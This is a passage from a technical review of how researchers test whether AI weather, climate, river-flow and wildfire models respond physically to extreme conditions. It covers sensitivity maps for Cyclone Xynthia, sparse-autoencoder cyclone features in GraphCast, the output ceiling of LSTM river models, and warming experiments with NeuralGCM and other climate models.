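The attributions matched the physics worst on the stable lobes, where the network's forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly there, so a network can have many wrong sensitivities and still forecast well. Part of the effect may come from their score, because one kind of disturbance grows much more than the others between the lobes, and a pattern with one dominant direction is easier to match. Still, their explanation probably applies to weather too. If a heatwave persists for a week under a stationary area of high pressure, an accurate forecast of its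 later days is weak evidence that the model responds correctly to the conditions that sustain the heatwave.

### Cyclone Xynthia

Real weather has no exact reference, but the adjoint of a good physical model comes close. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) used one to examine forecasts of Xynthia, a cyclone that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. For SFNO, a successor to FourCastNet, they calculated how the energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay depended on the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier. An earlier study had mapped the same kind of dependence with a physical model.

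The two sets of maps look very similar. In both, the wind energy depended most on a narrow filament of moist air west of Portugal. The filament was inside an atmospheric river, a long plume that carries moisture out of the tropics. The patterns for temperature and north–south wind also matched, although SFNO's were coarser and had weaker peaks. When the researchers looked back 48 hours instead of 24, the sensitive areas were farther west, as expected for a storm travelling east.

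They then changed the starting conditions in the direction the gradients indicated, by amounts similar to the usual errors in weather observations. This raised the wind energy, originally above 200 m²/s², by up to 70 m²/s², and the opposite change lowered it by about as much. As a control, they made the same changes 20° farther west, where the gradients were small, and the forecast hardly changed.

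Some of SFNO's dependence looks wrong. Its wind energy near the ground responded to conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical reason for this. SFNO also relied heavily on geopotential, which describes the height of pressure surfaces. In the physical model, geopotential follows from other variables, so this may be another case of credit moving between correlated inputs. The reliance on geopotential may also affect SFNO's forecasts, because sea-level pressure changed less in SFNO than in the physical model when the researchers altered the starting conditions.

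The training data included Xynthia, but Baño-Medina and colleagues argue that this matters little because the storm made up only 0.01% of the samples. A better reason is that training rewarded SFNO for correct forecasts and never for correct gradients, so memorising the storm would not by itself produce the right sensitivity map. The bigger limitations are that they compared the maps by eye and studied only one storm in detail.

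Other comparisons are less favourable. Higgs and colleagues report that in 2026 Tian, Holdaway and Kleist compared GraphCast's gradients with those of a physical model. GraphCast's sensitivity to moisture was about ten times too large, and its sensitivity maps lacked the expected upstream pattern.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, give another reason to distrust single cases. They used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting conditions of past forecasts until the forecasts matched what happened. In an earlier study of the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, the adjusted conditions also improved the forecast of another model, Pangu-Weather, about as much as GraphCast's, which suggested that the adjustments had corrected real errors in the starting data. When they repeated the experiment for 732 start times in 2020, the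 adjustments cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86% but Pangu-Weather's by 21% at most. Pangu-Weather's own faults may explain some of the gap, but Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments partly compensate for faults in GraphCast.

### El Niño, where no reference exists

Many extremes have no suitable adjoint. Chen and colleagues tried to judge sensitivities without one, using CTEFNet, a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. CTEFNet uses 12 months of maps of nine ocean and atmosphere variables to predict the temperature of the central Pacific for the next 24 months. Its training data came from 18 climate models, and the researchers examined its forecasts of 11 real El Niño events between 1980 and 2021.

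They checked the gradients in several ways:

- **Agreement across events.** They averaged the sensitivity maps of the 11 events and kept only the places where the average differed significantly from zero.
- **Leaving out one event.** They recomputed the average without each event in turn. The main patterns survived, even without the very strong events of 1982–83, 1997–98 or 2015–16.
- **Finite changes.** They altered sea temperature and wind in three regions along the patterns observed before each event. CTEFNet's forecast changed by about as much as the gradients implied.
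- **Known physics.** They compared the maps with established accounts of how El Niño develops. From about nine months ahead, a warmer eastern Pacific and stronger westerly winds raised the forecast, which fits the feedback in which warming weakens the trade winds and weaker trade winds cause more warming. A cooler tropical North Atlantic also raised it, as other research would suggest.

Agreement across events shows that the map wasn't produced by one unusual event. But all 11 maps came from the same network, so this check would miss a mistake that the network makes every time. Repeating the analysis with networks trained from other seeds would help find such mistakes.

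The finite changes test only whether the gradients describe CTEFNet correctly. In the convection experiment, the networks with badly wrong sensitivities passed the same check. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example from cBottle, a model that generates realistic states of the atmosphere from sea temperatures. Its gradients predicted yearly changes in its own global energy balance to within 0.07 watts per square metre. But in the Pacific, they were 10 to 100 times larger than sensitivities from physical climate models. The researchers suspect that cBottle relies strongly on the day of the year, which complicates the comparison.

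Of the four checks, then, only the one against known physics compares the network with the real world. It provides good supporting evidence for CTEFNet, because the maps have the right sign in several regions and develop in the right order. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had specified the regions, signs and months in advance, since the literature describes many routes to an El Niño and a map has many chances to match one. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistency with established dynamics, not as direct validation.

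### Cyclone features inside GraphCast

Instead of tracing a forecast back to the inputs, researchers can look for the driver inside the network. GraphCast represents the atmosphere at 40,962 points on the globe, with 512 internal numbers at each point, and updates these numbers in 16 layers. A single number usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the 512 numbers as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a much longer list:

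v ≈ b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆

Here *v* holds the 512 numbers, *b* is a constant, each *w* is a feature, and each *a* measures how active that feature is. At most 32 of the 4,096 activities can be nonzero at any point, which makes each feature more likely to represent something recognisable.

MacMillan and Ouellette applied this method to the eighth layer of GraphCast and found a feature that is active mainly where there are tropical cyclones. They measured the match with the F1 score, which is 1 if a feature is active at exactly the right points and falls with misses and false alarms. The cyclone feature scored 0.48, while the best of the original 512 numbers scored 0.01.

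A match between a feature and a physical phenomenon does not by itself show that GraphCast uses the feature. Another feature followed the extent of Arctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no ice data. The researchers suggest that the model infers the ice extent from the weather, but sea ice changes with the seasons, so any feature with the right yearly cycle would follow it.

They also changed the cyclone feature's activity during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. Increasing the activity by 5 or 10% at every step produced a stronger hurricane, and reducing it produced a weaker one. The storm kept roughly the same path and still weakened over land. Wind and pressure also stayed in gradient-wind balance, which FourCastNet's forecasts violated near the storm centre. An increase of 50% made the storm grow without limit, which is physically impossible.

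This experiment shows that the feature affects GraphCast's forecasts of storm strength, but not that GraphCast raises the feature's activity by the right amount when the ocean is warmer or the air is moister, because the researchers set that activity by hand. They also point out that the realistic balance may come from later layers correcting the disturbance.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, tested how stable such features are by training five sparse autoencoders from different seeds for each of GraphCast's 16 layers and comparing the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. In the eighth layer, all five autoencoders had a feature that followed the position of cyclones, but its typical F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, and in one autoencoder it scored barely higher than the next-best feature. The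 cyclone feature therefore depends partly on the autoencoder, and an evaluator should not treat its presence or absence in a single run as a fact about the weather model.

The results for storm strength matter more for extremes than those for position. In the autoencoder examined most closely, information about position was concentrated in the equivalent of about 19 features, while the match with intensity was spread over about 700. This may mean that GraphCast has no compact representation of intensity. It may also reflect the measure, which gives some credit to any feature whose activity is closer to the storm's relative strength than zero is, even if that activity does not rise and fall with the storm.

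In the deeper layers, the leading position feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later more closely than its current position. This is consistent with a model that gradually turns the present state into a forecast. But Liu and colleagues did not alter any features, so they conclude only that the features correspond to cyclones, not that GraphCast relies on them.

Even a feature that is stable and affects the forecast would not show that a model can extrapolate. The FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones failed on Category 5 storms but still forecast weaker ones well, so they probably had some internal representation of cyclones too. Researchers could test this by training sparse autoencoders on those networks and on the ones trained with all the data. If the cyclone feature stopped growing near 988 hPa only in the networks trained without strong storms, that would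 help locate the failure.

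## Changing the driver and watching the response

Feature attributions and gradients describe how a model behaves around real events. To find out what the model would predict for a stronger event, the evaluator can take a real case, raise the driver step by step past its training maximum while keeping the other inputs realistic, and record the prediction at each step. Plotting the predictions against the driver gives a driver-response curve, whereas a gradient gives only the slope of this curve at one point.

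Neither recall nor averaging over past cases should produce the right curve beyond the training range. The evaluator compares the curve with known physics, or with the curve of a trusted process model that receives the same inputs. For a river model and increasing rain, the comparison covers these features:

| Feature | Expected response | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | More rain gives more flow | Flow falls, or rises with an input that should lower it |
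| Slope | Each extra millimetre of rain adds a plausible amount of flow | The added flow is far too small or too large |
| Threshold | Flow rises faster once the soil is saturated | The curve has no bend, or bends at the wrong rainfall |
| Saturation | Flow levels off only if the real river would | Flow levels off near or below the largest past floods |
| Timing | The peak follows the rain, and comes sooner on wet ground | The delay is wrong or never changes |
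| Conserved quantities | All the rain flows out, evaporates or stays in the ground | Water disappears or comes from nowhere |

The evaluator should vary the driver over a range where the slope of the response is known to change, because a model that has learned only a straight trend can pass the test anywhere else. The evaluator should also start from several real cases, since the same storm has different effects on wet and dry soil.

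### Synthetic storms in Swiss rivers

In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) ran this test on rivers. They trained five LSTMs, each with 64 units, on ten years of daily data from 196 Swiss catchments. A catchment is the area that drains into a river, and its flow in millimetres per day is the volume of water that leaves it each day divided by that area. For comparison, they trained a hybrid, similar to the one in the US flood tests, that combines an LSTM with 16 copies of the conventional model HBV.

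They chose 25 catchments with a weather station inside or nearby and found 201 days in the test period with exceptionally heavy rain, between 34 and 139 mm. They replaced the rain on those days with the amounts that Swiss engineers use when designing flood defences, for storms that occur on average once in 50, 100 or 300 years. Some of these storms lasted one day, and others lasted three or five.

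The LSTMs' response to the synthetic one-day storms was much worse than the hybrid's, although they had done better with the real rain. Their median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency in the test period was 0.84, against 0.79 for the hybrid, and their error on the 201 wet days was smaller. The table shows how much the rain and the predicted peaks increased between the 50-year and the 300-year storm.

| Events | Rain | LSTM's peak flow | Hybrid's peak flow |
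|---|---|---|---|
| The three with the most runoff | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| The one with the most runoff in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

In the top row, the LSTM's peak flow per millimetre of rain drops by about a quarter. Hydrologists expect it to increase, because as a storm grows, more of the ground becomes saturated and a larger share of the rain runs straight into the river.

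The LSTMs' highest flow in any of these storms was 60 mm per day, when 304 mm of rain fell in one day. Baste and colleagues then tried up to 1,000 mm of rain a day for as long as five days, for a total of up to 5,000 mm, which is more than Switzerland's record for a whole year. The flow still didn't exceed 60 mm per day. At that rate, at most 300 of the 5,000 mm could have left the catchment in those five days, and nothing in an LSTM's design makes it account for the rest.

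The hybrid reached 144 mm per day, and its peaks rose roughly in proportion to the rain. This response is more plausible, but it comes from HBV's equations rather than from anything the hybrid learned from floods. HBV stores water in simple reservoirs whose outflow is proportional to their contents. Real flood peaks may rise more than proportionally with rain.

The LSTMs that did well on held-out floods in the United States were mostly tested on floods just beyond their training limit. The Swiss storms were much further beyond the training range, and the networks' equations show why they stopped at 60 mm.

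### Where the ceiling comes from

Each unit of an LSTM stores its memory in a cell state, *c*. For a single unit,

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old memory the unit keeps, the input gate *i* sets how much new information enters, and the output gate *o* sets how much the unit passes on. All three gates lie between 0 and 1. Values of tanh lie between −1 and 1, so the new information *g* and the unit's output *h*, its hidden state, do too.

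The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the 64 hidden states plus an offset *b*:

flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₆₄h₆₄

The sum is largest when every hidden state with a positive weight is at 1 and every one with a negative weight is at −1. It follows that

flow ≤ b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₆₄|

Training fixes every number on the right-hand side, so no amount of rain can raise its value, which averaged 73 mm per day for the Swiss LSTMs.

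The networks stopped at 60 because their units did not simultaneously reach the values that maximize the output. Suppose a network has two units with weights of 30 and −20 and an offset of 5. Its highest possible output is 55, which requires the first hidden state to be 1 and the second to be −1. If every storm that drives the first towards 1 leaves the second near 0, the network never predicts more than about 35.

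#### A ceiling below past floods

The largest flood in the training data was 183 mm per day, two and a half times the ceiling. Training could have raised the ceiling above that by making the weights larger, since the design doesn't limit their size. But only 66 days in the training data, about 0.01% of the total, exceeded 73 mm.

Baste and colleagues offer several reasons why training did not fit those days. The largest floods may come from a different process, in which water runs over the surface instead of through the soil, and learning it could have made the network worse at predicting ordinary flows. Networks trained on squared error tend to underestimate rare outliers, and measurements of extreme floods are noisy. The experiments don't show which of these reasons apply. The ceiling therefore results from training as much as from design, and the researchers think better training could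 raise it.

They also tried larger networks and more data:

| Network | Ceiling from the weights (mm per day) | Highest flow produced | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 units, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 units, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 units, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Both limits rose, but the highest flow produced stayed far below the largest flood in the training data. Giving the largest errors extra weight in training raised the ceiling to 101 mm, but the flows produced did not rise to match, and ordinary predictions got worse. Replacing tanh with a function that has no upper limit made training unstable.

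#### What the gates do in a one-day storm

Saturation, where cell states are so large that tanh can hardly rise any further, doesn't seem to fully explain the flat response. Baste and colleagues counted a unit as saturated if the absolute value of its tanh was at least 0.9. During the one-day storms, only about 41 to 75% of the units were saturated, and this share barely changed as the storms got heavier.

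A single day has so little effect because, under the equations, the new information *i* × *g* can change a cell state by at most 1. Tanh reaches 0.9 only when the cell state is about 1.47, so a unit that starts from zero needs at least two days to saturate. Saturation did increase in the three-day storms.

The gates restrict the response further, because they also depend on the rain. Suppose that after training, one unit has an input gate of σ(2 − 0.02 × rain), where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. With 50 mm of rain the gate is 73% open, but with 300 mm it is only 2% open, so it blocks most of the input from the larger storm. The researchers found that in most of the one-day storms, the input gate kept the rain out of the cell state or the forget gate discarded most of what the network had stored about earlier days.

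### Flow that rises with heat

A river model can also respond to the wrong input. In a rain-fed catchment, a few warm days without rain should lower the flow or leave it almost unchanged, because more water evaporates. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, checked this in 672 North American catchments where an LSTM predicted flow well. They calculated impulse responses, which show how a brief rise in one input changes the simulated flow over the following days.

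In over 70% of the rain-fed catchments, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even without rain. It also made water appear to move through the catchment faster. In snowy catchments, the network often treated potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water the air could take up, as a cause of snowmelt. Potential evapotranspiration rises in warm weather, when snow also melts, but it doesn't cause the melting.

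Bayati and colleagues suggest several causes. Temperature and flow may rise together in some seasons for unrelated reasons. A network trained on both snowy and rainy catchments may apply the effect of snowmelt to places without snow. The data may also leave out an important process, so the network uses temperature as a stand-in. All of these can improve predictions for past weather and still make the model wrong in a heatwave. However, the 70% figure counts catchments where the sign was wrong, and a wrong sign matters little if the effect is tiny.

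### Disturbances in an idealised atmosphere

Researchers can test a weather model, which has no single driver like rain, by disturbing the atmosphere in one place and checking how the effect spreads. Hakim and Masanam (2023) did this with Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* to find out whether the model had learned atmospheric physics or only patterns that keep forecast errors small.

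They began with the average winter or summer atmosphere, which is smoother than any real weather map in the training data. Pangu-Weather would normally start turning this average into weather, so they calculated how much it changed in one step and subtracted that change every time:

next state = N(current state) − [N(average) − average] + f

*N* is one step of Pangu-Weather, and *f* is any heating the researchers add. Without a disturbance, the atmosphere stays at its average, so any change comes from the disturbance. The effects of a local change spread outwards much as theory predicts, although the researchers had expected them to reach the whole globe at once, since nothing in training prevents that.

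- **Heating.** They warmed the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 °C per day. The winds near the heating formed the expected pattern, and waves spread into the middle latitudes over the next 20 days.
- **A disturbance in the jet stream.** A weak trough over the western Pacific grew into a realistic storm system and moved east. The same experiment in summer produced much weaker storms, as in reality.
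- **Pressure without wind.** They created an area of low pressure in the middle of the atmosphere and left the wind unchanged. After one hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 m/s. It then turned to the right as the Earth's rotation requires, and after six hours it blew almost around the low.
- **Hurricane seeds.** Weak lows over the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if their pressure was at least about 5 hPa below normal. When the researchers removed all moisture from the air, a low that had grown rapidly before now decayed.

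These results have the right signs, realistic timing and a threshold, and the dry-air experiment shows that Pangu-Weather's hurricanes depend on moisture. But Hakim and Masanam compared the results with earlier research and didn't run a physical model alongside Pangu-Weather. The disturbances were also of ordinary strength, so the experiments don't show whether Pangu-Weather can strengthen a storm beyond the strongest in its training data. The FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones failed to do this.

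Other models don't necessarily behave as well. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four AI weather models perfect values of temperature, wind or pressure partway through a 60-day forecast. In the real atmosphere these quantities constrain each other, so correcting one should improve the rest. Two general-purpose models spread the correction sensibly, even in the tropics, but the results for the other two were much less convincing.

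### The 2021 heatwave in a warmer climate

*Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an actual extreme, the heatwave that broke records across the Pacific Northwest in June 2021. NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google, solves the equations of air motion and uses a neural network for processes such as clouds. Its training data did not include the heatwave.

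The researchers wanted to change the temperature without changing the winds that brought the heat. In one version of the experiment, they kept pulling NeuralGCM's winds towards the observed ones. In the other, they started 1,000 slightly different simulations and discarded those whose winds matched the observations poorly each day. At the end, 86 remained, and their average reproduced the heatwave about as well as E3SM, a physical climate model, did.

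They then repeated the heatwave in the climate expected for 2050. They added the projected warming to the air and the sea, adjusted the sea ice, and added enough moisture to keep relative humidity the same. NeuralGCM's temperatures were close to E3SM's when E3SM had present-day soil. But when E3SM ran for five years in the warmer climate beforehand, its soil changed and its heatwave became much hotter than NeuralGCM's. NeuralGCM has no land component, and it has learned only how the land affects the air in today's climate.

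The agreement with present-day soil doesn't show that NeuralGCM has learned how warming intensifies heatwaves, because Duan and colleagues got a similar result by adding the projected warming directly to the observed temperatures, without a simulation. The test does show that NeuralGCM can maintain extra warmth through a six-day simulation without drifting back to its training climate, which some AI models fail to do. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) write in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* that the warming may not have been new to NeuralGCM, because its training data may effectively cover a change of that size.

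Chen, Leung and colleagues raised the sea surface temperature in NeuralGCM by 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C everywhere. In most regions, sea temperatures rarely vary by more than 2 °C from year to year, so the 3 and 4 °C increases were clearly outside the training data. NeuralGCM's global changes in temperature and rainfall were similar to those of physical climate models, although its warming high in the atmosphere differed. An earlier version had departed from the expected response at 4 °C, so results for one version may not apply to the next.

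### Eight models over a warmer sea

In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI climate models the same kind of test. The models take sea temperature as input and predict the atmosphere. For 1979 to 2024, most of them matched ERA5's average climate more closely than a conventional physical model did.

The researchers then warmed the sea by 2 and 4 °C. In physical models, the air over the sea warms by about as much as the water, and the land warms more.

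| Models | Response to a warmer sea |
|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Close to the physical model, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | General warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land |

The land should have warmed rather than cooled, and no score on past weather had revealed this error. NeuralGCM may have done well in large part because of its built-in equations. DLESyM has no such equations, but it may have done well because its input directly indicated that the land was warmer. The input map needs a sea temperature at every point, including on land, so its developers fill the land with values from the nearby ocean, and the experiment warmed those values too.

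ACE2, an earlier version of ACE2.1, also took the amount of carbon dioxide in the air as an input, and it accurately reproduced the warming of the past 80 years. But its responses were not entirely realistic when Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (*ACE2*, 2024) changed carbon dioxide and sea temperature separately. The two had risen together in the training data, so the model could get their combined effect right without learning the effect of each. Without carbon dioxide as an input, ACE2.1 underestimated the past warming as well.

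A correct response to a changed driver is evidence that a model can answer "what if" questions, such as how hot the 2021 heatwave would be in 2050. Forecast skill can't provide that evidence because it only measures accuracy under conditions that occurred. A model that passes the test still needs to be checked for skill. The Swiss hybrid responded more plausibly to extreme rain than the LSTMs but was less accurate on ordinary days.

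### Wildfires and the choice of algorithm

Researchers already use machine-learning models for extreme event attribution by changing the drivers given to the model. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (Chou, Zeger and Huynh, 2025) examines how reliable the resulting estimates are for California wildfires. Its data cover 17,910 fire days between 2003 and 2020, including 380 on which a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres.

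They trained five common algorithms, including random forests, boosted trees and logistic regression, and a sixth model that combines them. Each predicts the probability of such extreme growth from weather and land conditions. The researchers then gave each model the same days with the cooler temperatures of the pre-industrial climate and calculated

risk ratio = P(extreme growth today) / P(extreme growth in the other climate)

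A ratio of 2 means warming has doubled the risk, and a ratio below 1 means warming has lowered it. They also compared today's climate with the end-of-century climate under very high emissions.

| Other climate | Extreme days on which the models disagree about the direction | Highest estimate divided by lowest, typical single day | The same for all days combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 67% | 4.7 | 1.2 |
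| End of century | 18% | 3.4 | 1.7 |

On two thirds of the extreme days, an analyst could have concluded that warming made the fire more likely or less likely, depending on the algorithm, so each side in a lawsuit could choose a model that supported its case. Yet the models were almost equally good at telling extreme days from ordinary ones.

The estimates for all days combined agree much better because the data constrain them. About 2% of the fire days had extreme growth, so a good model's probabilities must average about 2%. Each day happens only once, so the data can't show whether its true probability was 4% or 6%. Two models may therefore have the same overall accuracy but give different risk ratios for the same day. If one gives a probability of 6% in today's climate and 5% in the pre-industrial climate, its risk ratio is 1.2. If the other gives 4% and 5%, its ratio is 0.8.

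Chou and colleagues tested whether better scores lead to better estimates of the effect of warming, using 500 artificial datasets they created with a known true effect. They compared 25 combinations of an algorithm and a method for correcting its probabilities. For the pre-industrial climate, the typical correlation between the Brier skill score and the error in the risk ratio was 0.43, so the score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in that error. Calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, had a stronger correlation with it, at 0.76. For the much hotter end-of-century climate, both correlations were below 0.4.

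The Brier score has this weakness because it covers only today's climate, where outcomes have been observed, while the risk ratio also depends on predictions for a climate with no observed outcomes. The models' calibration was also far worse on the hottest days in the record than on the coolest. The 18% in the table therefore does not prove that the end-of-century estimates are more accurate. A larger change in temperature makes it easier for models to agree on the direction, even if they are all wrong about the size.

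### When the altered input could not occur

The main objection to all these tests, which also applies to SHAP, is that an altered input may be physically impossible. If the evaluator adds 10 °C to a heatwave and leaves the soil moist and the sky cloudy, a strange prediction is weak evidence of how the model would handle a real record heatwave. Baste and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own storms. They changed the rain but not the temperature or sunshine, so they can't fully separate the effect of extreme rain from the effect of an unfamiliar combination. They also used rain measured at single stations, although the networks had trained on averages over whole catchments.

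The objection doesn't apply to the LSTM's ceiling, which follows from the weights and holds for every possible input. It has some merit for the shape of the curve below the ceiling, but Baste and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the rain only on days that were already very wet, when the other inputs suited a storm.

A more thorough remedy is to change related inputs together. Duan and colleagues raised moisture along with temperature, and Chou and colleagues used data that adjust the dryness of the air and of dead vegetation to the new temperature through physical calculations. Those data still keep wind and rain fixed, so they do not show the full effect of climate change on fires.

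The evaluator can also use an algorithm to search for the change, while limiting its size. Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, used NeuralGCM's gradients to adjust the weather eight days before the peak of the 2021 heatwave, with a penalty on large adjustments. The resulting heatwave was up to 3.7 °C more intense than the worst of 75 ordinary simulations. Nearly all the adjustments were smaller than the differences among those simulations. But small changes in each variable may still combine unrealistically, and a search for the hottest outcome may find a fault in the model instead of a possible heatwave. Running a physical model from the same starting state would help distinguish the two.

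Climate simulations avoid the problem in another way, because a climate model can supply the true answer for the altered case. In *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning*, Loer, Schillinger and Sippel (2026) trained a network only on simulations from one climate model to predict European temperatures from the air circulation and the level of global warming. They tested it with further simulations in which the same climate model reproduced given winds in a pre-industrial climate. This let them compare the network's predictions for those winds without the warming with the temperatures the climate model produced. The comparison shows whether the method can work, but the simulated temperatures are only as realistic as the climate model.

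Natural experiments use real changes in the driver, so they need no invented inputs. During El Niño, for example, the atmosphere responds in a physically consistent way to a change in sea temperature. *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints of hydrological behavior* (Kirchner, 2026) applies the same idea to rivers. It estimates how flow responds to rain of different intensities on wet and dry ground, once from measurements and once from an LSTM's predictions for the same days, and compares the two estimates. Correlations among the inputs affect both in the same way.

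Natural experiments can only test a model within the range of what has already happened. Most of the AI models that Henn and colleagues tested reproduced the effects of El Niño about as well as the physical model or slightly better, but three of them simulated cooling over land when the whole ocean warmed.
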